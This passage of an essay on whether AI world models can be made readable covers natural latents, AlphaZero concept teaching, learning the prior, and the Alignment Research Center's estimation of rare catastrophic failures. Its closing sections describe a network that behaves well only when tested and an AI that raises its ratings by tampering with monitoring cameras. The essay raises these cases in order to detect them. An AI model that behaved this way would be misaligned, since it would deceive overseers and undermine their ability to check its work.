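Another difficulty concerns Ruthenis's argument in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 4* that histories with several levels are simpler to describe. A commenter pointed out that if the basic laws of physics are very simple, those laws and the initial state of the universe already generate its whole history, so adding cells, organisms and markets could only make the description longer. Ruthenis conceded the point.

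He then tried to repair the argument. As time passes, ever finer details of the initial state affect what happens, so a longer history requires specifying that state to more decimal places. Describing later high-level events might be a shorter way to specify those decimals than writing them out. The commenter was not convinced, because if this were right, it would be surprising that the laws of physics are so simple.

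The commenter's example suggests that levels mainly save computation. An engineer with a model of water and concrete might work out in an afternoon whether a flood barrier will hold, which nobody could do by simulating every particle since the beginning of the universe. A comment in the same exchange proposes measuring complexity under a limit on memory, which might favor descriptions with several levels. Such a measure would support Ruthenis's argument better than length alone.

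Some researchers have already moved away from total length. *Research Directions in Condensation* describes Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) as dealing with how to organize descriptions of the world into conceptual parts. *Condensation and Relevance* compares one element of the theory to a library's card catalogue, which people use to find the books they need for a particular question. A world model organized this way would be much closer to being readable in parts than one that is merely short, although some parts might still be hard to read.

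### Whether people and machines would share concepts

A reader also needs to understand the model's concepts. A natural abstraction is a high-level concept that many different learners would arrive at because the world's structure favors it. If most useful concepts are natural abstractions, most of the concepts in a machine's model should be ones that people already have or could have reached themselves.

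In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove results about when such sharing is guaranteed. They imagine two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who each learn a model of the same two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe about X₁ and X₂, but they may explain those observations with different latents, which are variables in a model that nobody observes directly. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions.

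The first is mediation. Once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so learning one gives no further information about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The second is redundancy. Either observable is enough to work out Λ without the other:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. If X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated portions of the gas, the temperature can be determined from either one. Someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about the molecules in one portion by examining those in the other.

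Their first theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. Intuitively, everything X₁ and X₂ have in common has to pass through the mediating latent, and a redundant latent is something they have in common.

The second theorem concerns translation. Suppose Alice's and Bob's latents both satisfy mediation. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, the result follows from the first theorem. For the converse, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁ and also of X₂, which is the redundancy condition. Both theorems still hold approximately if the conditions do.

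These results concern translation between ontologies, but their assumptions exclude much of what an overseer would want. Alice and Bob have to agree on how to divide the data into X₁ and X₂, and on how likely each observation in that data is. The second assumption fails where a superhuman world model would be most valuable, which is where its predictions differ from people's. The theorem still holds if Alice and Bob disagree about other observations, so it could cover the parts of the model where people and the machine make the same predictions.

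Natural latents also don't always exist. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only when X₁ and X₂ are independent apart from an exact constraint linking them. Most relationships are looser than this. For example, a student's scores in two exams might be correlated because both depend on ability. Ability might satisfy mediation, but neither score reveals it exactly. Practical cases usually involve approximate natural latents, and how useful a translation is then depends on the size of the error.

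The theorem also guarantees only that some function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, and that function could be too complicated for anyone to find or understand. If a human concept such as temperature is natural, the machine's latent contains enough information to recover it, but expressing one of the machine's own concepts in human terms requires the machine's concept to be natural.

The older essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, online by February 2023, applies the idea of natural abstractions to the world models inside AI systems. It also argues on engineering grounds that many parts of an advanced AI, including its planner, would need to use the same world model, so the model's concepts would have to share a consistent format. People who worked out that format could decode the whole model at once instead of one concept at a time.

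The essay also cites evidence against this. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model gave the new location when prompted about the tower, but did not mention the tower when prompted about Rome. The essay suggests that researchers may have missed a unified world model, or that one appears only in more capable systems. Language models were much weaker then than they are today, but Anthropic's later finding about Claude and bananas provides similar evidence.

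Even natural concepts can fit together in several incompatible ways. People can group humanity by country, profession or political movement. Each grouping yields useful concepts, but nobody can recover the concept of a mathematician from a list of ethnic groups. A commenter on the essay objected that an AI's training would determine which groupings it learned. Another said that people can understand one of an AI's concepts only if a natural abstraction exists, the AI has learned it faithfully, and people are capable of understanding it. The commenter thought these conditions were reasonably likely to hold for trees and dogs, but it is much less clear that they hold for the concepts in a superhuman model of biology.

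### The exchange over the agenda

Ruthenis's main evidence that a world model can be readable is his claim that people can read their own. One critic replied that this is false in most domains, at least for skilled people. Fluent speakers, for example, follow grammar rules they can't state. Ruthenis answered that people do have to reverse-engineer their instincts, but that they can access everything they consciously know, including all of science and technology.

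The critic replied that science is a collective effort, so it accumulates mostly through steps that people can explain to one another. Individual scientists often can't explain their own thinking, such as their sense of which problems are worth pursuing. The critic's argument is stronger. Published science shows that a very large body of readable knowledge can exist, but people filtered out what they couldn't explain before publication.

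The same critic agreed that people would find a great deal of new knowledge in a machine's world model if they understood it as well as their own. But the critic doubted that a readable model could compete with ordinary AI, and guessed that readability would set it back by about "4 GPTs" of progress, so a readable world model taken from a future GPT-10 would be about as useful as GPT-6. The critic called this a wild guess with huge uncertainty, and it is not based on any measurement. Even if the guess is right, a readable model could still be worth having if it were good enough for the few problems Ruthenis wants to solve.

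Another commenter cited a theorem that Shane Legg published in 2006, which implies that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to some level of complexity must be roughly that complex itself. A powerful world model therefore can't be simple. Ruthenis replied that people can understand parts of a complex text separately, as they can with Wikipedia. This is a good answer to the theorem, and it supports the claim that a complex model can be readable in parts. Ruthenis also expects people to use the model in parts, although he thinks they could in principle understand the whole.

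There is also no obvious limit to what a world model might contain. A commenter remarked that one could research wrinkled shirts forever, down to how a sheep's diet affects its wool, and that only an agent with goals has a reason to study one thing rather than another. Ruthenis suggested that people could choose the data, for example by including only what is relevant to one phenomenon. He added that a good model constructs details on demand, as people can imagine a triangular lightbulb without storing a description of one. Both would shorten the text people have to read.

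A critic also objected that methods that rely on careful human work will fall behind methods that rely on computation, because computing power grows exponentially while the supply of researchers hardly grows. Ruthenis replied that his method would automate everything except the final reading. Translation into a familiar language would add a roughly fixed amount of work, and readers would need to study only the modules they cared about. Language models that can take in very long texts might help them. The critic doubted that anyone could automate the earlier steps without first automating AI research as a whole.

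Ruthenis is probably right that reading a few modules would take little labor compared with building the model. His claim about the overhead of translation is weaker because the invariance theorem doesn't establish it. And if language models do most of the reading, people again have only indirect access to the model, even if it is written in Python.

The most practical objection came from a researcher familiar with program induction, the attempt to infer programs from data. The researcher wrote that the agenda seemed to need a major revolution in the field or even a complete solution to its central problem. People in the field had already used neural networks for years and proposed hierarchical representations for decades, so the researcher asked what Ruthenis had that they lacked. Ruthenis compared the situation to travel before the car, when reaching 120 kilometers an hour might have looked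 like a problem in horse breeding. He planned to use other tools, including the theory of natural abstractions. The researcher asked whether that theory had produced any practical algorithms.

Ruthenis promised to answer in private because he was wary of describing his advantages in public. He also thinks researchers shouldn't publish detailed designs for powerful compression algorithms, since others could use them to build dangerous AI. That may be a responsible policy, but it leaves outsiders with little to evaluate.

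Published work on program-like world models is still far from what he wants. *One Life to Learn* says that earlier research focused on simple, deterministic environments with plenty of data and human guidance. The rebuilt Crafter game involves chance and gives the learner no human guidance. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* discusses systems that learn video games by building explicit causal theories, and reports that the languages available for those theories are restrictive.

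The agenda had no prototype when Ruthenis published it. He considered the theory of how to learn abstractions well developed for cases where someone supplies suitable data. Finding that data automatically is a separate problem, because a system has to recognize which observations are examples of the same thing before it can learn what they have in common. In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3*, he writes that he has not yet done much work on this problem.

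## The view that large models will be unreadable in any notation

Ruthenis hopes a good enough compressor will produce a text people can follow. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts this is possible for a model rich enough to support artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He accepts that some notations are easier to read than others, but he thinks even the best one would leave far too much to explain.

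### Millions to trillions of unlabeled parts

Byrnes's argument concerns the information a system learns from data, not the code its engineers write. In a language model, this information is the weights. In another system, it might be a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables influence which others and probabilities show how strongly. In either case, nobody has specified what the learned parts should stand for.

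Byrnes makes the comparison in a review of *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a post by John Wentworth, one of the two researchers behind the theorems on natural latents. Suppose a neural network needs 5,000 unlabeled parameters to solve a problem, and a probabilistic program, which represents uncertainty explicitly, needs five. The program is easier to understand. Now suppose the network needs a quadrillion parameters and the program a trillion. Nobody can read either one, even though the program is still a thousand times smaller.

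Byrnes expects an AGI's model to contain millions, billions or trillions of elements because it has to cover so much. It would include the facts that tires are usually black and that some people frown on wearing white after Labor Day, and a sense of which inequality to try on a particular kind of math problem. When a critic guessed that a readable image classifier might take a few hundred lines of code, Byrnes replied that people recognize tens of thousands of kinds of object. He thought it more realistic to compare a neural network with 100 million weights to five million lines of Python containing a million meaningless variable names, and said he would find the Python only slightly easier to understand.

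At 50 lines to a page, that program would fill 100,000 pages. If an expert needed an hour to work out what each variable meant, that step alone would take 500 reader-years. That is a lot of work for one image classifier, but a large institution could do it. The strength of Byrnes's argument therefore depends on where in his range the true number falls. If people could explain each element in a 20-word sentence, one person could read the explanations of a million elements in less than a year, but a trillion would take about 700,000 reader-years.

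One commenter on Wentworth's post gave a reason to expect that a world model would need many parameters. Probabilistic models need far fewer parameters than neural networks only when people already understand the process well, as in a physics experiment, or when the data are so noisy that there is little to learn from them. A model of the whole world would rarely meet either condition.

Critics replied that even an unlabeled structure would be an improvement. One said that a statement such as "ENTITY 92852384 implies ENTITY 8593483" would be a lot of progress, since people don't yet understand the internal structures of neural networks. Another argued that it would be a major advance in interpretability to discover that a neural network was doing Bayesian inference on some enormous Bayesian network, and that people who used a Bayesian network in the first place would already know this about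 their system. Byrnes agrees that this is a reason to prefer such systems, but considers it a very minor one.

### A network with its names removed

Wentworth thinks people overestimate how readable probabilistic models are because they see them with helpful names attached. He uses an example in the style of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal models. The season affects whether a sprinkler runs and whether it rains. Either can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. With random strings in place of the names, the network looks like this:

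x17 → k42  
x17 → m08  
k42, m08 → r55  
r55 → t93

We can add some numbers to see how much a reader could still learn. Suppose that when x17 is true, k42 is true 10 percent of the time and m08 is true 60 percent of the time, independently. r55 is true exactly when at least one of them is. t93 is true 80 percent of the time when r55 is true and 5 percent when it isn't. A reader can calculate that when x17 is true, t93 has a 53 percent chance of being true, and that forcing k42 to be false would lower this to 50 percent. The reader can also see that k42 affects t93 only through r55.

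A reader can understand the network's structure but not its names. With the original names, the calculation means that turning off the sprinkler in the rainy season hardly makes the sidewalk any safer. Without them, a reader can't tell what the network describes. Wentworth points out that the same mathematics could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's productivity.

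Wrong labels can do more harm than missing ones. Suppose someone swapped the labels for the sprinkler and the rain. The network's predictions would stay the same, so testing them would not reveal the error. But a reader would now expect turning off the sprinkler to cut the chance of a slippery sidewalk from 53 percent to about 13 percent. Wentworth suggests we may be lucky that neural networks are winning, because their lack of labels makes our ignorance obvious.

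Wentworth takes interpretability to mean connecting the parts of a model to things in the world. In a neural network, that might mean finding a neuron that responds reliably to trees. If a Bayesian network has a node labeled "tree", people would still have to establish that the node tracks trees, and the label doesn't help them do so. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) had already questioned the common claim that linear models, which add up weighted inputs, are interpretable and deep neural networks are not.

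Some commenters objected that labels are often part of what people know about a model. If a weather record has a column for rainfall, the matching variable has a known meaning, and removing its name loses information. This objection is a good one for variables that people measure, but a large world model would also need many variables that the system created. Others pointed out that when people build a model by hand, they decide what each symbol means. Wentworth answered that even in human-written programs, variables drift away from what they supposedly represent, and that many ordinary bugs are examples of this. He agreed that the problem is much worse when a machine generates the program.

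Wentworth's argument therefore works better against learned models than against hand-built ones. For this reason, Byrnes thinks the post's title is too strong and would have preferred one saying that logical and probabilistic systems can also be giant inscrutable messes.

### Readable models of complicated things

In the same discussion, the pseudonymous writer Gwern proposed a rule: "Any model simple enough to be interpretable is too simple to be useful." He added that a model which appears to be both interpretable and useful is not really interpretable. Byrnes called the rule an exaggeration. His own version is that any model simple enough to be interpretable is too simple to suffice for AGI.

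A researcher who works on probabilistic programming disagreed with both of them and gave two examples of systems with readable structures. One learns handwritten characters by writing small programs that generate them. The other models a time series, such as monthly sales figures, by combining components for trends, repeating cycles and sudden changes. People can inspect the result to see whether the series is likely to be periodic. Both systems are readable because their designers restricted them to building blocks that people understand.

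The researcher's larger examples were the Unity game engine, which models a physical world; Pixar's RenderMan, which models how light forms an image; and GLEAMviz, which simulates how epidemics spread. These programs may be too complex for any one person to understand, but the researcher considers them far more interpretable than neural networks, and they are obviously useful. They are good counterexamples to Gwern's rule.

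These programs are weaker evidence against Byrnes because people wrote them, rather than a machine learning them from data. The researcher acknowledged that automatic program writing was still at an early stage. Language models have since become much better at it, and the 16,000-line toolkit that Ammann cites is one example. But rebuilding a toolkit whose purpose people already understand is easier than discovering the right concepts for a new subject.

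Byrnes also asked how anyone would put English labels on the intuitions behind the physicist Edward Witten's mathematics or Martin Luther King Jr.'s speechwriting. Byrnes thought language models might learn to supply informative names, though people would then have to check them. These examples suggest that a world model could be readable where science already has good concepts, as it does for optics and epidemics, and much less readable where even human experts can't explain what they know.

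### Yampolskiy's argument about complete explanations

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) argues more generally, in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, that for some decisions of an advanced AI, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible to people. His example is a neural network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to approve or refuse a mortgage. An explanation that listed all hundred facts and every weight would be accurate but not very useful. An explanation based on the two most important facts would be easy to follow but would ignore the other 98, and the decision might have been different without them.

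Changing the notation doesn't remove this dilemma. Yampolskiy notes that people could in principle convert any neural network into a large decision tree of "if" statements, but says this would make it only human-readable, not human-understandable. Converting even the 81-weight network for the heated room could produce up to 697 cases, each with its own temperature formula, if each of the network's sixteen intermediate units outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative, as is common. Together, the formulas would contain almost 2,800 numbers. Some other media would be even harder to read than weights. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* points out that if a system used physical artificial neurons, reading the strength of its connections could be a massive undertaking.

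Yampolskiy supports his claim with a counting argument about lossless compression. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. Any given method can shorten fewer than one string in 500 by ten bits or more. If a decision corresponds to one of the remaining strings, any complete explanation is about as long as the original computation.

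The mathematics is correct, but it concerns all possible strings, and most of those are random. Strings with a pattern can be much compressed, as when the million-entry multiplication table shrinks to one line of Python. To reach his conclusion, Yampolskiy would have to show that an advanced AI's decisions resemble random strings more than multiplication tables. He considers an AI that makes only decisions it can explain, and objects that it would sometimes have to reject the best decision. This objection holds only if some of the best decisions have no short explanation.

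Yampolskiy also argues from differences in intelligence. An adult who explains to a five-year-old where babies come from has to simplify a lot, and he expects the gap between a superintelligent AI and an adult to be larger. But the child will understand the full explanation in ten years, so the comparison doesn't show that any concept is permanently out of reach for adults who have time, tools and colleagues.

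Rao (2025) proves a related result in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. He treats an AI system as a function f and an explanation as a function g that approximates f, and measures the complexity of each by the length of its shortest program. If g is simpler than f, g must give a different answer for at least one input. Otherwise the shortest program for g would also compute f, and f would be no more complex than g. He also shows that for a broad class of smooth functions, the complexity of an accurate explanation can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. As a rough illustration, trying ten values of each input means 1,000 combinations for three inputs and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred.

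This rules out a simpler explanation that is accurate for every input, but it doesn't show that people can't read the original. Rao counts a function as interpretable if its shortest program is shorter than some threshold, which he leaves open. The threshold might be very high for a large institution that divides the reading among its staff. He also proves that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate for a limited range of inputs. An overseer who wants to know what a model predicts about one flood barrier may need only such an explanation, so the result is fairly encouraging for models that are readable in parts.

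Sarkar, in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, agrees that explanation may never catch up with the size of models. He finds this less troubling than it seems, because models can be useful even when both they and their explanations are incorrect. That is more reassuring to someone who wants a helpful forecast than to someone who has to certify that a system is safe.

### The assumption that interpretability needs

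None of these arguments establishes how many of a machine's concepts people can learn. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe what interpretability researchers have to assume about this. People already have some of a machine's concepts, and could learn others with effort or a good explanation. The rest are "alien concepts", which affect what the machine does but which people can't understand at all.

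Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hopeful assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important for the behavior of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak form is that they can understand most of it. If even the weak form is false, interpretability research faces obstacles that better techniques won't remove.

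They offer the principle as a conjecture, without arguing that it is true. They have not yet defined the class of systems it covers, and a narrow enough class would make the principle true but uninteresting. Their template for a future proof is the result in computer science that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. Perhaps any mind of a certain kind can likewise understand any other. But a simulation can take an extremely long time, and so might understanding. The strong principle could therefore be true even if Byrnes is right that nobody would ever finish reading the model.

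Their account of explanation also weakens Yampolskiy's dilemma. They argue that people can interpret a network only at a chosen level of precision, and that an explanation at maximum precision would include a lot of noise. Insisting on 100 percent accuracy may therefore make an explanation worse. But they accept that guarantees for safety-critical systems may require very precise explanations, so the dilemma remains serious for the proofs Dalrymple wants.

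### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess offers some evidence on whether people can learn a machine's concepts. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, its network encodes many human chess concepts, although its training included no human games. We would expect this if those concepts are natural abstractions. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

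The researchers represented each concept as a list of numbers, v, that they could compare with the network's internal activity. AlphaZero chooses a move by looking ahead along many possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the continuation it preferred and a worse one it had considered, and solved this problem:

minimize ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

Here zₜ⁺ is the network's activity at step t of the preferred continuation, and zₜ⁻ is its activity at the same step of the worse one. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strongly present in the preferred continuation as in the worse one at every step. Minimizing ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v, keeps the concept simple by setting most of those entries to zero.

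This produced many candidates, including familiar concepts and ones that applied to only a single position. The researchers first kept only those that helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero choose better moves in new positions. That step removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 percent of the remainder because patterns from human games could describe them as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games could. Fewer than 18 of every 1,000 candidates remained.

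Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts. They first solved a set of puzzles, then saw AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers gave them no names or descriptions of the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
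| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters solved 25 percent of the puzzles before the lesson and 47 percent after it. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, provoking a pawn move that weakened the enemy king, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness later made it worthwhile to give up the queen for two less valuable pieces, with no immediate gain. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two afterward.

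The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* described AlphaZero's knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The published version calls the study a proof of concept. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other strong moves, so the lesson may only have encouraged the players to look for strange ideas. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players at this level are less susceptible to it. The puzzles may also have varied in difficulty. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small, because whole-puzzle gains and losses spread this way over 13 concepts would give an error of at least 0.3. Even with the larger error, the average would be more than two standard errors above zero.

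We also can't infer from the study how common alien concepts are. The researchers selected concepts that another network could learn, yet one of them reported in a talk, *Alignment and Interpretability* (Kim 2023), that there were some that no expert learned. But the grandmasters had limited time and saw only a few examples. Kim says coaches can spend weeks, months or even years teaching players this strong one new thing.

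The grandmasters also learned from examples rather than from a text, and the researchers warn that their own verbal descriptions may not fully capture the concepts. People may therefore be able to learn some of what a machine knows even if nobody can write it down in a readable form. But this kind of teaching is slow. Each concept took about eight puzzles and the attention of one of the world's best players. At that rate, a world model with a million unfamiliar concepts would require about eight million puzzles, and an expert who studied four concepts a week would need almost 5,000 years to study them all.

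## The view that people can use and check a model they cannot read

A grandmaster who studies AlphaZero's puzzles has to learn each concept before using it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has looked for ways to use a machine's knowledge without learning it first. In 2020 he proposed a method called learning the prior, in which a machine searches for a text about the world and people judge it a little at a time. He now leads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit working on a bolder approach that doesn't require anyone to understand the machine's knowledge at all.

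### Choosing a text that is plausible and predicts well

Christiano began with a problem in ordinary training. Suppose a developer trains a neural network on forecasting questions from the past few years and then asks it about the coming years. Many rules fit the old answers equally well, and the details of training determine which one the network learns. Nobody has checked whether it is sensible to apply that rule to the future.

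He wanted people's own sense of what is plausible to decide instead. Let x stand for an old question and y for its answer. Z is a text of background knowledge, such as a few forecasting models, some assumptions, and an estimate that each person with a new disease infects between two and three others. The machine looks for the Z that maximizes

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

where the sum covers all the old questions. Prior(Z) is the probability that people give the text before they see the data. P(y | x, Z) is the probability that someone who accepts the text would give to the correct answer. People can't make these judgments for every text and every question, so they make some of them, and neural networks learn to predict the rest.

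After the search, people use the winning text to answer a random sample of the new questions. Another network learns to imitate their answers and then answers the remaining questions. Because the sample is random, those questions are like the ones it trained on, and networks do well on such questions on average. People do the extrapolation from the past to the future themselves, using the text.

Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, illustrates the method with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labeled photographs happens to be standing on snow, but some in the new ones are on grass. One candidate text describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Another describes it as any picture with a lot of white in the bottom half. Both descriptions fit the labeled photographs, and a network might well learn the second.

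Suppose people give the wolf text a prior of 0.01 and the snow text a prior of 0.00001, and that a reader of either text would give the correct label a probability of 0.95 in each of 100 photographs. In natural logarithms, the scores are:

| | Wolf text | Snow text |
|---|---|---|
| log Prior(Z) | −4.6 | −11.5 |
| Fit to 100 photographs | −5.1 | −5.1 |
| Total | −9.7 | −16.6 |

The wolf text scores higher only because of the prior. But the prior counts only once, so enough photographs can outweigh it. If snow is easier to recognize than a wolf-like face, a reader of the snow text might give each correct label a probability of 0.98. The snow text would then overtake the wolf text after 223 photographs. If that reader gave the correct label for a husky on grass a probability of 0.001, that one photograph would cancel the gain from about 220 others. With billions of examples, human judgment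 can therefore rule out a bad text only if that text fits the data no better than a good one, or if the data include some exceptions.

One critic objected that people are bad at assigning priors even to fairly simple statements, which is the main reason we need science. The critic also asked how the method differs from training a machine to make predictions and explain them, and penalizing explanations that sound suspicious. The reply was that such a machine could predict in one way and explain in another. In learning the prior, people use the text to make the predictions, so they will predict badly if it leaves out something important.

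### A library that nobody could read

If Z is a few pages long, the predictions can be no better than a person's would be after reading those pages. Christiano therefore considered a Z the size of a library, or even a text of trillions of words. No one could read a text that long, and writing it all down would be impractical. He suggested that a second model could stand in for the text by producing any passage on request. For example, it would return word number 5,000,000 if someone asked for it.

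He doubted that one long string of words would work, and preferred a structure in which each complicated idea leads to slightly simpler ones until a person can understand them directly. If every idea led to ten simpler ones, twelve steps would reach any of a trillion passages, and a person following a single path would see only about 120 ideas. For harder questions, two AI systems could debate what Z implies and quote short passages from it to a human judge.

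People would never read this library in full, but Christiano expected its passages to remain readable. Z is only meant to help people, or people aided by machines, make predictions, so a passage that none of them could use would not improve the score.

Barnes is less sure that words are enough. Someone could describe a husky in a sentence, but a text containing everything a vision network has learned about images would be extremely long, and it is hard to imagine written instructions for predicting how proteins fold. Barnes suggests that Z could instead be a neural network with notes attached, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". This helps because people can leave some parts of the network unexplained. A blind person labeling the photographs from text alone would have to calculate edges and shapes from the pixels. With a network that detects floppy ears, tails and fluffy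 coats, the same person could label most of the photographs easily.

The notes might be wrong, as with the swapped labels in Wentworth's sprinkler network. Mislabeling the snow detector as a husky detector would not make the predictions on the labeled photographs less accurate. Barnes proposes that people judge the notes and the wiring together when they estimate the prior. If a strong signal from the "snow detector" were enough to set off the "husky detector", without any contribution from ears, tail or coat, people would rate the combination as implausible. This would work for dogs because people know what a dog looks like. For protein folding they might have no idea which wiring to expect, and Barnes admits that nobody knows what kind of notes would let people use everything a network has learned.

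This version of the method is close to microscope AI, except that Barnes would search directly for a network that people can understand. Both approaches fail if no such network exists for a given body of knowledge.

### Irving's objection about similar statements

The method needs a prior for the whole of Z, and it is not clear how people could estimate one for a text they can't read. Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, described this difficulty in notes he wrote in January 2021, which appeared in *Learning the smooth prior* the following year. He considered four slightly different wordings of a statement like "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like ...", and a fifth statement that tomatoes are usually red. Suppose each of the five has a probability of 0.9.

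The four statements about huskies are true or false together, so the probability that all four are true is still about 0.9. Adding the statement about tomatoes lowers it to about 0.8, since the color of tomatoes has nothing to do with huskies. Treating all five as independent would give 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. For a thousand rewordings of one statement, the same mistake would give about 10⁻⁴⁶ instead of 0.9.

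Sorting the statements into groups would solve this if the groups had clear boundaries. Irving pointed out that a language model can change a statement about huskies into one about tomatoes in small steps, with each statement closely related to the last. There is no obvious place along the way to stop treating the statements as related.

People usually cope by thinking about a few statements at a time. Irving hoped that the probability of the whole text could be worked out from the probabilities of small groups of statements, but didn't know how to state this assumption precisely. Taken literally, it is false, and two fair coin tosses give a counterexample. Suppose a text states that the first coin is heads, that the second is heads, and that the two match. Each statement has a probability of one half, each pair has a probability of one quarter, and all three are true together a quarter of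 the time. If the third statement instead says that the coins differ, the probabilities for single statements and pairs stay the same, but the three can't all be true. A judge who looked only at pairs could not tell the first text, which might well be true, from the second, which contradicts itself.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, thought that debate could handle the problem. One AI system might claim that the whole text has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, and split this into 10⁻¹³ for the first half and 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half given the first. The other might answer that the figure for the second half should be 10⁻¹¹. They would keep halving the disputed part until it was a single sentence, and a person would decide which system was right.

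Irving replied that this procedure takes the assumption about small groups for granted, because the person judges only one or two statements at the end. Shah said the last question is how probable one sentence is given the rest of the text, which a person can't tell immediately. He thought the debaters could continue from there by quoting whatever was relevant, as in any debate about a large body of evidence. Neither could say what such a debate would look like in practice, and Irving took this as evidence that a workable procedure might not exist, or would at least take work to find. They agreed that a rough version of the assumption might be good enough if researchers understood how it fails and left a suitable safety margin.

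Irving also saw an advantage in basing all the answers on one text. He borrowed an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, who argued that government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to demand, and higher minimum wages only if it doesn't. An AI system could recommend stimulus to one person and higher minimum wages to another without anyone noticing the contradiction. A method that had to estimate the probability of the whole text would do better if it looked for such conflicts.

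Christiano originally imagined Z as a text much larger than the neural network that produced it. He later came to think that Z should reflect the structure of an ordinary trained network and be about the same size as its weights, because the weights already compress the data and Z only has to do as well as they do. He set aside the problem of readers with limited time for the moment, and considered a person who could study all of Z in detail. Irving also thought that Z would probably end up being the weights of a network. If they are right, learning the prior doesn't avoid the problem of interpreting a neural network.

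### Explanations written for an algorithm

Learning the prior also has a weakness that better texts would not fix. A commenter on Christiano's proposal imagined a final network that learns from N human answers and then gives 10N answers of its own, with a one in 10N chance of a catastrophic answer each time, both during training and afterward. The network would have about a 90 percent chance of getting through training without a catastrophe, and about a 63 percent chance of causing at least one afterward. Christiano agreed that the method controls only the average quality of the answers.

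Much of the Alignment Research Center's current work is aimed at calculating the chance of such rare failures without waiting for one. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, and each holds for one input in a million. Someone testing random inputs would need about 10¹⁸ to see one catastrophe. Someone who knew from the network's structure that the conditions were independent could estimate the probability of each separately, using about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results.

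A person can understand that structure, but the center expects most of what is inside a neural network to be far too complex for anyone to understand fully. It wants an explanation written in a formal language. The explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm, rather than a person, would read it and use it to estimate how often the network does something catastrophic.

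The center sets a standard for such an algorithm, which it calls the matching sampling principle. The algorithm G receives the network's weights θ, an explanation π and a tolerance ε. It may take about as long as running the network on 1/ε² random inputs, and it has to be at least as accurate as the average of that many runs:

(G(θ, π, ε) − true average)² ≤ ε² × Var(output)

With ε at 0.01, for example, the algorithm can take as long as about 10,000 runs, and its error should be at most one percent of the output's standard deviation. The explanation can't be much longer than the weights. The full version also requires the algorithm to answer randomly chosen questions about the network, and the explanation has to be fixed before anyone chooses them. Otherwise, the explanation could simply contain the answer.

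The algorithm also must not assume that outputs it hasn't computed resemble the ones it has. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, of which there are about a million, and outputs 1 on all 100 that the algorithm tries. A pollster would conclude that the average output is probably close to 1. If a rough analysis had suggested an average of zero and the explanation gave no reason to expect anything else, the center's algorithm would answer 0.0001, because it has computed the outputs for only 100 of the million inputs. This answer seems perverse for an honest network, but a network that behaves well only when it is being tested would mislead the pollster, and the center wants estimates that don't depend on the network's good behavior.

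The same explanations might also help detect unusual behavior. Suppose people rate an AI system's work by watching it through cameras, and an explanation attributes its high ratings to the work usually being good. If the system then gets a high rating by tampering with the cameras, the usual explanation doesn't account for that rating. An algorithm that could detect the difference would raise an alarm, even if no person understood the explanation or the tampering.

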